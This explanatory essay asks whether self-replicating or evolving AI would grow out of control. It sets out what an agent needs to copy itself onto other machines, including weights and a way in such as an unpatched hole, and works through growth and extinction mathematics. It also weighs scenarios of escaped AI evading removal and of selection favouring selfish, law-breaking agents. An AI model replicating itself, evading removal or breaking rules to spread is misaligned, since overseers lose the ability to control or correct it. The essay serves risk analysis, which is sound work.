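# Would self-replicating or evolving AI necessarily grow out of control?

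## What the dispute is about

Self-replicating AI is AI that installs a working copy of itself on another machine without human help during the process. Researchers disagree about what would happen if such systems escaped. Some expect them to multiply and evolve until nobody could stop them, while others expect rival systems, human breeders or adapting defences to contain them. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge and would be particularly hard to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their case for general readers. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at the AI company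 Anthropic suggesting that small models may be months away from copying themselves across smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

A replicating AI would not *necessarily* grow out of control if there were one realistic way for it to stay small, but the danger could still be serious.

### What an AI system needs in order to copy itself

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. To copy itself from a rented server to a second machine, an agent needs its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the software that runs the model, and the software that turns the model's text into commands. The second machine must have enough memory and processing power, and the agent needs a way into it, such as a password or an unpatched security hole. The agent then has to install the weights and software there and start the copy.

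Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, built a test in which an AI system must get past the target machine's login, transfer the code and weights, install the model so that it answers queries, and start the agent software. They define self-replication as producing a running, separate copy with the same functionality as the original. "Separate" means that the copy keeps working after the original stops. An agent that calls a model on a company's servers fails this condition however often it copies its own software, because the company can stop every copy by switching off one service. The functionality condition matters because an agent might install a weaker model on the second machine, and that model may be unable to install anything on a third, in which case replication would stop there.

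Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving a model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that relies on a language model for its thinking. Such an agent only has to copy the text files, not the weights, but it depends more on outside resources. If the model behind it runs on a company's servers, the agent doesn't meet Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication. It might still spread, so a strict definition leaves out some things that people have reason to worry about.

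Replication also depends on what happens before and after a single act of copying. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of tests called RepliBench, include obtaining resources and persisting on the new machine for long periods among the abilities a replicator needs. A copy that an administrator deletes within the hour adds nothing to the population unless it has already made another.

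### Copying, evolving and improving

Copying alone produces more of the same agent, but evolution also needs heritable variation and selection. Suppose the agent keeps a file of notes and sends it along with each copy. If one copy writes down a quicker way to install the model, its own copies start with that advice. Families of copies then differ in the advice they inherit, even though their weights are identical. Such inherited differences are called heritable variation. If the families with better advice leave more copies, the advice becomes more common, which is selection.

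Notes are a realistic example. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* lists prompts, code and notes among the things a parent model could hand down. The differences could also be deliberate. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, a language model might predict what it needs to survive and then find code that meets that need, a little like bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages.

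Selection can happen with or without human control. In the abstract of their PNAS paper, reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, draws much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI. A company that tries ten variants of a model and keeps the most helpful one is selecting as a dog breeder does.

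People worried about runaway copying long before anyone understood evolution. In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling*, which retells a fable at least as old as the Greek satirist Lucian, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets how to stop it and chops it in two, and both halves keep fetching. These brooms multiply without changing. In Boudry's Darwinian version, the brooms that best dodge the axe go on to multiply. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the difference between copying and evolving in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts that he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals do it, and looked for the least complexity a machine needs in order to evolve. His answer was a constructor that builds whatever machine a stored description specifies. Given a description of itself, the constructor reproduces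 by building a new machine from the description and copying the description into it. A change in the description then passes to the next generation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann showed that such changes could produce offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* appeared in 1966, after his death.

A system can replicate without evolving if every copy is exact, including its notes and settings. It can also improve without replicating, because self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own capability or that of its successor, which doesn't require more copies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that AI could soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). A laboratory could repeat that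 process for years, replacing each model with its successor, and never have more than one in service.

Real systems can combine these ingredients. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, improves itself through breeding. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the new version on coding tasks. The versions inherit code and differ from one another, and the tests largely determine which ones are used to produce further versions. But Boudry points out that people chose the tests. The agents also don't reproduce on their own in the outside world.

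### Four claims inside "out of control"

The claim that replicating AI would get out of control can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often lends little support to the others.

The most modest claim is persistence, meaning that once loose, some copies would survive somewhere whatever people did. A population of replicators that outlasted a long, well-funded attempt at removal would be good evidence for this claim, and a record of complete eradications would be evidence against it. Boudry, a critic of the more alarming forecasts, largely accepts it. He finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, thinks that stamping it out completely would probably be very hard, and notes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Persistence doesn't require large numbers, since a few hundred copies idling on forgotten devices would be enough.

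Continued growth is a claim about the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it fails or someone removes it. If R stays constant, a single copy has on average

$$N_n = R^n$$

descendants in the *n*th generation. With R at 2, the thirtieth generation contains about a billion copies. With R at 1.1 it contains about 17, and with R at 0.9 the line has most likely ended. Modest differences in R therefore decide everything, and nobody can read R off a laboratory demonstration, because it depends on how fast defenders remove copies and how many vulnerable machines remain. What would count as evidence is a census of copies in the open, over many generations, continuing after the easiest targets have gone.

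Tests of a model's abilities are informative about growth mainly when the model fails them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reasons that a model that cannot do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole sequence. Even if a model did carry out the whole sequence on a prepared network, R would still be unknown.

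A stronger claim is that replicating AI would evolve against human interests. For this, copies must differ in some inherited trait, the trait must cause them to leave more copies, and the trait must harm people. Success at copying doesn't always involve harm, since a variant might spread simply because it needs less memory. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think harmful traits would evolve anyway, arguing that selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. Boudry argues that to show this in AI, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with the deceptiveness both inherited and useful for reproduction in the environment where selection happens. A chatbot that lies in a single test falls far short of this. Still, Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine*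 that superintelligent AI which reproduced autonomously and without supervision could be a grave danger to human societies. They disagree with the alarmed side mainly about whether AI is heading that way.

Catastrophe, finally, is a claim about the scale of harm, and anyone who makes it has to explain how a large number of copies would ruin lives. The copies would not have to evolve, since a million identical ones that knocked out hospital computers would be a disaster. Nor would they have to be very clever, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates its mammalian hosts. Direct evidence would arrive too late to be useful, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the damage done by comparable replicators and estimates of how much computing power a population of a given size could seize. Boudry treats computer viruses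 and worms (programs that spread copies of themselves from machine to machine) as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s without bringing civilisation close to collapse. That is evidence about self-copying software, but it is weaker evidence about software that can work out for itself how to enter an unfamiliar device. *Personality self-replicators* takes the intermediate position that text-file agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses and still be unlikely to threaten human existence.

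### Why people expect runaway growth, and why others do not

The case for runaway growth starts with the possibility that each copy of an AI could make another. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an early experiment in which researchers told an AI to clone itself and then program the clone to do the same, a cycle that could in principle continue indefinitely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection would also make the copies harder to control. Any imperfect control removes the copies that are easiest to remove and leaves those best at evading it, much as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. They also observe that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, and conclude that an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

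This argument is persuasive about why removal would get harder, but less so about why R would stay above 1 as the supply of vulnerable machines shrank, since an instruction to repeat forever does not create more vulnerable machines.

The example of bacteria can also support the opposite conclusion. In a flask, bacteria keep doubling until food runs low and waste builds up. Rival strains then compete for what is left, and many variants disappear. Replicating AIs might likewise compete for a limited number of machines they can break into, evicting or wrecking one another. Boudry similarly argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, that predators rarely kill off all their prey, and that feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones.

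Competition between variants for limited resources is a good reason to expect a ceiling on the population of self-replicating AI. Biologists call this ceiling the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. But competition is a poor reason to expect extinction, because particular strains of bacteria die out all the time while bacteria as a whole persist, and the surviving strains are the ones that competed best. Competition might even help produce the aggressive traits that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. The ceiling could also be uncomfortably high if the available resources include most of the world's poorly secured devices.

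Others trust defenders to contain such AI, because defenders adapt too. Boudry gives the example of malware. A new virus gives its maker a temporary advantage, and some viruses even mutate their own code to evade antivirus software, but defenders update their protections long before every computer is infected. He calls this an arms race, in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other and neither side wins for good. He expects docile AIs to do much of the hunting for feral ones. On this view, feral AIs may persist without causing a catastrophe, as long as defenders keep pace. Boudry acknowledges one exception, a rogue AI that improves itself so rapidly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond, but he thinks this very implausible.

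Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are much less sure that defenders would keep pace, because evolving AI could inherit what its parents had learned and redesign itself deliberately, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. The disagreement is therefore partly about rates. If a security patch takes a week to reach most machines, a replicator that doubles every month would grow by less than a fifth in that time, while one that doubles every day would grow 128-fold.

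## What models of growth and competition imply

A self-replicating AI whose numbers doubled every day would go from one copy to about a billion in 30 days. The equation for this kind of growth, called exponential growth, is short. Let $N$ be the number of copies at time $t$, measured in days. Let $b$ be the copying rate, meaning how many new copies an average copy makes per day, and $d$ the removal rate, meaning the share of copies that break down or that defenders delete per day. Then

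$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b - d)N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-d)t},$$

where $dN/dt$ is the speed at which the population changes and $N_0$ is the number of copies at the start.

A copy survives for $1/d$ days on average and makes $b$ new copies on each of those days, so the reproduction number is $R = b/d$. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and shrink if R is below 1, but R alone doesn't determine how fast. If the average copy makes two others, R is 2 however long copies last, but the population doubles about every 17 hours if they last one day on average and every 69 days if they last a hundred.

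Estimates of the replication rate differ enough to change the projected growth substantially. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic expects a replicator on cheap devices to take roughly a day to double at first. According to Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the same experiments, a smaller model needed 28 to 51 hours just to get a model running on a new device, and a larger one needed 71 to 150 hours. If each copy works on one device at a time, spends all its time on this step, and nobody removes any copies, one copy becomes about 55 million in 30 days when doubling takes 28 hours, about 18,000 when it takes 51 hours, and 28 when it takes 150 hours. Growth would be faster if copies worked on several devices at once, and slower if defenders caught some of them.

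### Growth under a ceiling

Exponential growth can't last, because every copy needs a machine and there are only so many machines. The usual correction is the logistic equation,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right),$$

in which $r$ is the growth rate while machines are plentiful (the $b - d$ of the exponential equation) and $K$ is the carrying capacity. While $N$ is tiny compared with $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half the carrying capacity each copy multiplies at half its original rate, and at $K$ growth stops. No replicator grows forever, then, and this much is simply arithmetic.

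How reassuring this is depends on the size of $K$. Volny reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, which spread through cheap Android TV boxes, could carry about 133,000 copies of a model. With that ceiling and a population that starts at one and initially doubles every day, the logistic equation puts the population at half the ceiling on day 17 and at 99% of it on day 24. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay each of those dates by only ten days. So if $K$ included most of the world's reachable computing power, the ceiling would offer little protection.

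$K$ also depends on the defenders. Suppose there are $M$ places where a copy could run, and that a copy's attempts fail whenever it picks a place that another copy already occupies. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = bN\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right) - dN,$$

which is the logistic equation again, with a carrying capacity of

$$K = M\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

Here R is the reproduction number when all the places are free. With R at 10, the population settles at nine tenths of the available places, and with R at 1.5, it settles at a third. In the second case, if defenders removed copies 1.5 times as fast, R would fall to 1 and the ceiling to zero. They would only have to remove copies, on average, before those copies had replaced themselves, without needing to find every copy at once.

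At the ceiling, each copy leaves one successor on average, because most of the places it tries are occupied. Replicating AI on a fixed supply of machines therefore cannot keep growing in the long run, though it could persist for as long as the machines do.

Sceptics of Anthropic's warning argue, in effect, that both $b$ and $M$ are small. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that some cybersecurity experts think models are too big to move around efficiently and couldn't draw on enough computing power to operate independently. Anthropic's own figures partly support them. By Volny's account, one model with 26 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) had to run across fifteen TV boxes, so a "place" for such a model is a whole group of boxes. The 133,000 copies in the Kimwolf example would share computing power equal to at most about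 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, or roughly one three-thousandth of a processor each. The copies would be very hard to clear away, but they would run extremely slowly.

But the ceiling $M$ needn't stay fixed. Anthropic also warned that future systems might target data-centre processors. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the company's experiments didn't demonstrate this. Unlike a bacterium, which usually can't enlarge its flask, an AI that worked out how to run on a new class of hardware would raise $M$, and logistic growth would resume from wherever it had levelled off.

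### Why small populations often die out

The equations so far describe averages, which don't reliably predict what happens to a single copy. Even when R is above 1, an administrator might delete the only copy before it copies itself.

The probability of this is easy to work out if copying and removal happen at random, at constant rates, and independently for each copy. Let $x$ be the probability that a single copy's whole line of descendants eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability $d/(b+d)$, or copying, with probability $b/(b+d)$. Removal ends the line. Copying leaves two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability $x^2$. So

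$$x = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,x^2.$$

The equation has two solutions, $x = 1$ and $x = d/b$. The smaller of them is the right one, so if $b$ is larger than $d$ the line dies out with probability $d/b$, which is $1/R$. If $b$ is no larger than $d$, extinction is certain. For $n$ founders, all $n$ lines have to die out, and the probability is

$$\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n.$$

If a replicator copies itself one and a half times as fast as defenders remove it ($b = 1.5d$), the chance of extinction is 2/3, or 67%, with one founder and $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%, with ten.

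A single escape by such an AI would therefore most likely die out, so a replicating AI wouldn't *necessarily* grow out of control. But this is weak reassurance, because ten separate escapes have the same odds as ten founders, and a company or a criminal could easily start many copies at once. Once the population has grown, chance will still wipe it out eventually if there is a fixed ceiling on its size, but the expected wait rises roughly exponentially with that ceiling. For thousands of copies with R well above 1, the wait would be longer than a human lifetime.

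The extinction formula assumes that founders die out independently, which probably makes it too pessimistic about defenders' chances. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same software, so a single patch or detection rule might remove them all at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds its mathematical model around such common failures, which can strike every member of an AI lineage together. If one patch can remove every founder, the chance that they all die out is at least the chance that somebody deploys it in time, whether there are ten founders or many more. Heritable variation would weaken this advantage, since a patch that stops most copies might miss a few that differ.

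Cooperation between copies could give defenders another way to contain them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) first models agents that work alone. In each round, an agent's attempt to set up more agents succeeds with probability $q$, each success adds $\kappa$ agents on average, and a fraction $\mu$ of existing agents is lost. A population of any size grows when $q$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$, or equivalently when $R = \kappa q/\mu$ is above 1.

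They then let the agents pool their work on a shared attempt whose chance of success, $p(N)$, rises with the number of agents. The growth equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the length of a round. R now depends on $N$. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of the search for a way in, every tenfold increase in useful work removes the same share of the remaining failures. For illustration, suppose that a tenfold increase in agents removes a twentieth of the failures, that $\kappa$ is 2 and that $\mu$ is 0.2, so that the attempt has to succeed 10% of the time for the population to hold steady. If ten agents succeed 5% of the time, their R is 0.5 and they will probably die out. A hundred agents succeed 9.75% of the time and still fall just short. At about 113 agents the population starts to grow, and a thousand agents have an R of 1.4, though no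 individual agent has become any more capable.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Defenders who reduce the population below the threshold can expect it to collapse, so early removal is very valuable. But researchers who see ten agents die out in a laboratory learn little about whether a thousand would, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments.

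The threshold's reliability depends on two simplifications that Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. They hold $\kappa$ constant, so their population never runs short of machines and has no upper limit. They also hold $\mu$ constant, although a thousand agents might be much easier to notice than ten. If losses rose with population size faster than success did, growth would stall and there would be no takeoff.

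### What happens when variants compete

Suppose now that the copies differ. The standard model of two populations that compete for the same resources dates from the 1920s and is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For variants A and B it reads

$$\frac{dN_A}{dt} = r_A N_A\left(1 - \frac{N_A + \alpha_{AB}N_B}{K_A}\right),$$

$$\frac{dN_B}{dt} = r_B N_B\left(1 - \frac{N_B + \alpha_{BA}N_A}{K_B}\right).$$

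$N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of copies of each variant, $r_A$ and $r_B$ their growth rates when machines are plentiful, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ the maximum numbers each would reach alone. The coefficient $\alpha_{AB}$ measures how much one more copy of B slows A's growth, relative to one more copy of A. If the variants need exactly the same machines and affect each other only by occupying them, both coefficients are 1.

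Suppose A has a ceiling of 100,000 and B has one of 110,000, perhaps because B needs slightly less memory and can keep running on machines where A can't. A has filled its ceiling when one copy of B appears. A has stopped growing, but B still has room to grow. As B pushes the total above 100,000, A shrinks. B keeps growing until A has disappeared and there are 110,000 copies of B, a tenth more than the original number of replicators. This illustrates the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two populations with identical needs can't coexist indefinitely.

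The takeover would be slow because B's advantage is small near the ceiling. If both variants can double daily when machines are free, B needs about six months to match A's numbers. The first attempt would also probably fail. In a full population the average copy leaves one successor, and by the extinction formula, a variant that averages 1.1 has a 91% chance of dying out if it starts from a single copy. But a population of 100,000 could produce such variants repeatedly, and a takeover requires only one of them to survive.

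If A and B tend to use partly different machines, the coefficients fall below 1 and both can survive. With ceilings of 100,000 each and coefficients of 0.5, each variant settles at about 67,000. Greater variety then increases the total number of replicators, to about 133,000 from the 100,000 that either variant would reach alone.

As in the example of bacteria in a flask, the equations imply that competition for machines can eliminate variants but not the population as a whole, and that the survivors tend to be the better replicators.

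Alex Washburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology from Princeton, applied the ecology of competition to self-replicating AI in an October 2026 essay. He relies on the ecologist David Tilman's R\* rule. R\* is the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain itself. It isn't a reproduction number, despite the similar name. When several species compete for one limiting resource, the species with the lowest R\* wins, because it uses the resource down to a level at which the others can't replace their losses.

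The example of A and B works the same way. Suppose there are 200,000 usable places. A fills 100,000 of them and needs at least 100,000 free to maintain itself. B needs only 90,000 free, and once B has reduced the number of free places to that level, A dies out.

Washburne uses the rule mainly to forecast what AI models will look like. He treats customers as the scarce resource and expects small, specialised models to win them by doing particular tasks more cheaply. That is a breeder scenario, since people choose which models to run. Applying the rule to feral AI takes further argument. For an escaped AI, the scarce resource would be vulnerable machines, and the rule would predict that the smallest model still able to break into one wins. But Washburne also observes that bigger models have been better at many tasks, such as writing a phishing email that would fool a particular relative. Once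 the easy targets were occupied or patched, a model might need more skill to find the next one, and the smallest might no longer win. Tilman's rule also assumes that there is one limiting resource and that competitors affect one another only by using it up, whereas an AI could evict its rivals.

Washburne doesn't think replication is new, since older malware could already send itself to everyone in a victim's address book. He thinks the important change is that an AI model can do many more things along the way, such as imitating a familiar voice or replying on topic in an existing email thread. In the growth equations, these abilities would raise $b$ and, by opening up machines that older malware couldn't reach, $M$. The R\* rule predicts that the winner will leave less of the resource unused than the loser did, so it gives no reason to expect the population to stay small.

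### When competition does lower the total

Rivalry can reduce the total number of replicators when rivals do more than take up space, most obviously when they destroy each other's copies. Suppose that variants A and B could each reach 100,000 copies alone, and that this destruction makes both competition coefficients 3. If the two are evenly matched, they hold each other to 25,000 apiece, for a total of 50,000, half of what either could reach alone. This balance is unstable. Once one variant gets slightly ahead, it eliminates the other and then recovers to 100,000.

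The total population falls permanently only if the winner is good at fighting and bad at using machines. Suppose A is peaceful and has a ceiling of 100,000 copies, while B spends so much effort on fighting that its ceiling is 60,000. If each copy of B does twice as much harm to A as another A would ($\alpha_{AB} = 2$), and each copy of A does half as much harm to B as another B would ($\alpha_{BA} = 0.5$), then B can invade a population of A and A can't come back. The total falls by 40% and stays down. People might not welcome this, since all the remaining copies specialize in attacking other software.

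Some evidence suggests that replicators don't always end up fighting. *Tapes Together Strong*, a 2026 study of programs that can edit and overwrite one another, found that self-replicating programs developed non-destructive strategies on their own and kept using them. But the study placed the programs in social dilemmas, where cooperation could benefit them. Two AIs competing for the same TV box may have nothing to gain by sparing each other.

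Parasites can hold a population down for longer. A parasite here would be a program that can't break into machines itself but hijacks replicators that have. Suppose it needs 20,000 replicators around it to find new victims as fast as it loses old ones. When there are more than that, the parasite multiplies and brings their number down. When there are fewer, it dwindles before it can wipe them out, and they recover. In the simplest models, the replicators settle near 20,000 even if they could otherwise reach 100,000 or a million. The parasite is also a self-copying program running on other people's machines, so whether the owners are better off depends on what it does there.

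Replicators can also use up their hosts. Suppose that every machine a copy occupies is lost afterwards, because the copy ruins it or because the owner notices and patches it. With R at 2, growth stops once half of the vulnerable machines are gone, since the average copy then finds only one new host. The outbreak carries on downhill for a while after that. The share of machines it has used by the end, $z$, satisfies

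$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz},$$

which gives about 80% for an R of 2 and 58% for an R of 1.5. After that the replicators are extinct, even though defenders never became any faster at removing them. If patches are what took the machines out of circulation, this is a good outcome. If the replicators destroyed them, the population has died out only after wrecking most of what it could reach, and the lack of persistence is no argument against catastrophe. A steady supply of new unpatched devices would let some copies hang on in either case.

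Selection can even drive a population extinct. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 small language models competed in each generation, each with 40 units of computation. The original type spent 15.6 units on development, which left enough for 24 offspring at one unit each. Two mutations that caused models to make exact copies of themselves far more often spread through the population, as expected if competition favors better replicators. Then a mutant appeared that had destroyed its own genes and barely trained its model, which left more computation for offspring. It won 99 of the 100 draws that decided the parents of the next generation. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

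This is an exception to the rule that competition does not wipe out the population. It happened because having more offspring gave the mutant an advantage before it was clear whether those offspring worked. It also depended on a population of only 100 in which each generation completely replaced the last. On the open internet, older copies would still be running when the mutant's defective offspring failed, and they could take back the machines.

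A more practical way to keep the numbers down is to fill the machines with harmless software beforehand, and Boudry's hope that benign AIs will outcompete feral ones depends on something like this. If a fraction $h$ of the usable places already has an occupant that a replicator can't dislodge, the replicator's R falls to $R(1-h)$, and it can't spread if $h$ is greater than $1 - 1/R$. To prevent spread, the harmless software must hold more than two thirds of the places if R is 3, and more than one third if R is 1.5.

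By Tilman's rule, a feral AI that needed fewer resources should eventually displace the harmless occupants. But the rule describes organisms that live on what they can find, and people can keep reinstalling the software they prefer, even if it is less efficient. The argument is weakest in assuming that a replicator "can't dislodge" the occupants. Any occupant it can remove holds the space only until the replicator arrives, and the cheap devices in Anthropic's tests are the ones whose owners are least likely to be looking after them.

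### Can a market contain rogue machines?

In legitimate use, AI systems multiply because firms pay for them. If firms would pay only for well-behaved ones, market forces might keep their growth under control. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes examine this possibility in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), using a model that leaves people with a great deal of control. In the model, machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each firm has one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, and the machine's AI decides how to divide the output. An AI of type $h$ uses the first $h$ units of output to build machines that carry an exact copy of its own code, and the rest becomes consumer goods.

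Production uses up each machine, so to keep the number of machines steady, each one must build one replacement. The efficient type has $h = 1$. A copying error can create a rogue machine with $h$ slightly above 1, which builds more than one successor and leaves less for people. If there is enough electricity, its R equals $h$.

If buyers can read a machine's code perfectly, the market can stop rogue machines from spreading. Suppose machines with $h$ above 1 sell for nothing and all others sell for the normal price. A firm that owns a rogue machine would be paying for electricity to make worthless goods, so it cuts the supply until the machine makes at most one copy of itself, and the rogue line never spreads. But Ely and Szentes show that transparency alone doesn't guarantee this. If all machines sell at the same price, firms have no reason to limit the rogues' electricity, and the rogues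 spread even though everyone can see what they are.

The result disappears as soon as transparency is less than perfect. Ely and Szentes let buyers observe how many machines a machine has built, plus a random error that is never larger than $a$. A normal machine builds one, so any reading up to $1 + a$ could come from a normal machine. Even if buyers scrap all the offspring of every machine with a higher reading, a rogue's growth factor per generation is

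$$h \cdot G(1 + a - h),$$

where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no larger than $x$. At $h = 1$ this equals 1. For $h$ slightly above 1, the gain from extra copies is proportional to the deviation, while the risk of detection is far smaller, since only the most extreme errors would give the machine away. So some slightly greedy machine always spreads. By their main theorem, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce nothing but machines and human consumption is zero, however accurate the monitoring.

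The theorem gives the direction in which the economy drifts but not the speed. Suppose monitoring error is at most 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line to zero as its size approaches that limit. A machine that builds 1% too many copies escapes detection 99.5% of the time, so its line grows by a factor of $1.01 \times 0.995$, or about 0.5% per generation, and takes about 140 generations to double. If monitoring becomes ten times as accurate, the most successful rogue line takes about 14,000 generations to double. So if buyers scrap the rogue machines they detect, better monitoring can greatly delay the model's final outcome, though it can't change it. That delay might be as good as a solution for machines that last several years, but software that copies itself daily goes through 140 generations in less than five months.

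Several of the model's assumptions favor people. The supply of electricity is fixed, which limits the number of machines, and firms can always unplug a machine. Consumption still falls to zero because firms can't tell which machines to unplug. Other assumptions work against people. Consumers can only buy and sell, so they can't pass laws, inspect code by other means or agree to shut down production while their consumption collapses. The model therefore gives a good reason to doubt that prices alone would control AI that takes part in making its own successors. It gives much less reason to expect that an actual society would let its consumption fall to zero without intervening.

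The favourable theorem is also of little use against an AI that has already escaped. A replicator on a hijacked TV box doesn't need a buyer, and the box's owner unknowingly pays for its electricity. Perfect transparency would still help, but only by making it easier to find and delete the copy, so the outcome would again depend on the removal rate $d$.

Imperfect monitoring is less of a problem in Lo and Zhao's model, where people help AI systems recover from failures and try to direct this help to the systems that have benefited them. Selection then favours some helpful behaviour, provided that people's accuracy is above a certain minimum and the AI systems can't easily recover by themselves. Accuracy needn't be perfect because each AI system is either helpful or self-directed, with nothing in between, whereas the rogue machines that ruin Ely and Szentes's economy differ only very slightly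 from the ones people want.

Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, an AI population that can't restore itself after failures can't drive humanity to extinction, because as the human population shrank, it could give the AIs less help, and their population would shrink too. This protection wouldn't apply to an AI that could recover and spread without people.

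## Whether selection would favour AI that escapes human control

The rogue machines in Ely and Szentes's economy start as copying errors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that errors aren't necessary, because companies and governments will create selfish AI and spread it through ordinary decisions. Dan Hendrycks is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and his argument has four steps:

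1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
2. Companies and countries compete so intensely that selection, more than anyone's intentions, will decide what AI is like.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore be selfish, and people will lose control of their future.

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and those differences must be heritable. AI can meet these conditions without copying itself, because firms use many different models, drop the ones that do badly and copy the designs that do well. Hendrycks thinks this is enough to predict some basic traits of future AI even though nobody knows how it will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity.

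He illustrates the competition with a story in which companies give AI agents increasingly open-ended jobs and, after months without a serious mistake, stop checking the results to save money. Most firms tell their agents not to break the law, but less responsible firms only tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options and tend to do better, so they spread at the expense of the others. Some become so enmeshed in power grids or financial systems that switching them off would be very disruptive. Eventually AIs design the next generation of AIs, and people have little say in what it is like. One careful developer can't prevent this by building altruistic AI, since less altruistic AI from other developers would outcompete it.

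A "selfish" AI here is one that behaves in ways that promote its own spread with little regard for people, whether or not it has feelings. Altruism evolves in nature, mainly where it helps relatives or where others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that surpass them at everything, because people aren't the AIs' relatives and would have little to offer in return.

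The point about options is close to a theorem. Suppose an illegal act would bring in $g$, the chance of getting caught is $p$, and getting caught costs $F$. An agent that breaks the law only when $g > pF$ never does worse on average than one that always obeys. But this leaves out how other people treat the two agents. A bank that can tell them apart may refuse to give the unscrupulous one access to its accounts, and the lost business could easily exceed the illegal gains. As with the rogue machines, much depends on whether buyers can tell which kind of agent they are buying.

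Hendrycks also suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years means one every two and a half seconds, which is conceivable for agents that edit a line of their own instructions and copy themselves. A company that releases three new models a year would produce only 240 generations in that time. Generations could pass as quickly as Hendrycks suggests only once AIs were running their own development, so this speed can't explain how people would lose control in the first place.

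### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in response to Hendrycks. They object that Lewontin's conditions are so undemanding that we learn little about what will evolve from knowing that they are met. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations on several scales. Populations with plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and change in small steps are at one extreme. Empires are a marginal case, because successful ones conquer their neighbours but don't produce offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they don't mutate, although the more infectious ones survive.

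AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several ways. Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from any competitor, so the lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can also replace a whole design, while evolution mostly makes small changes. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on engineers' foresight. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, and they keep the changes they like.

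These differences are less reassuring than they look. Borrowing genes from unrelated lineages helps bacteria become resistant to antibiotics faster. Foresight is reassuring only if people exercise it. An AI that redesigned itself to avoid deletion would also be guiding its own evolution intelligently. It would be far from blind natural selection on Godfrey-Smith's scales, yet it is one of the cases people fear most.

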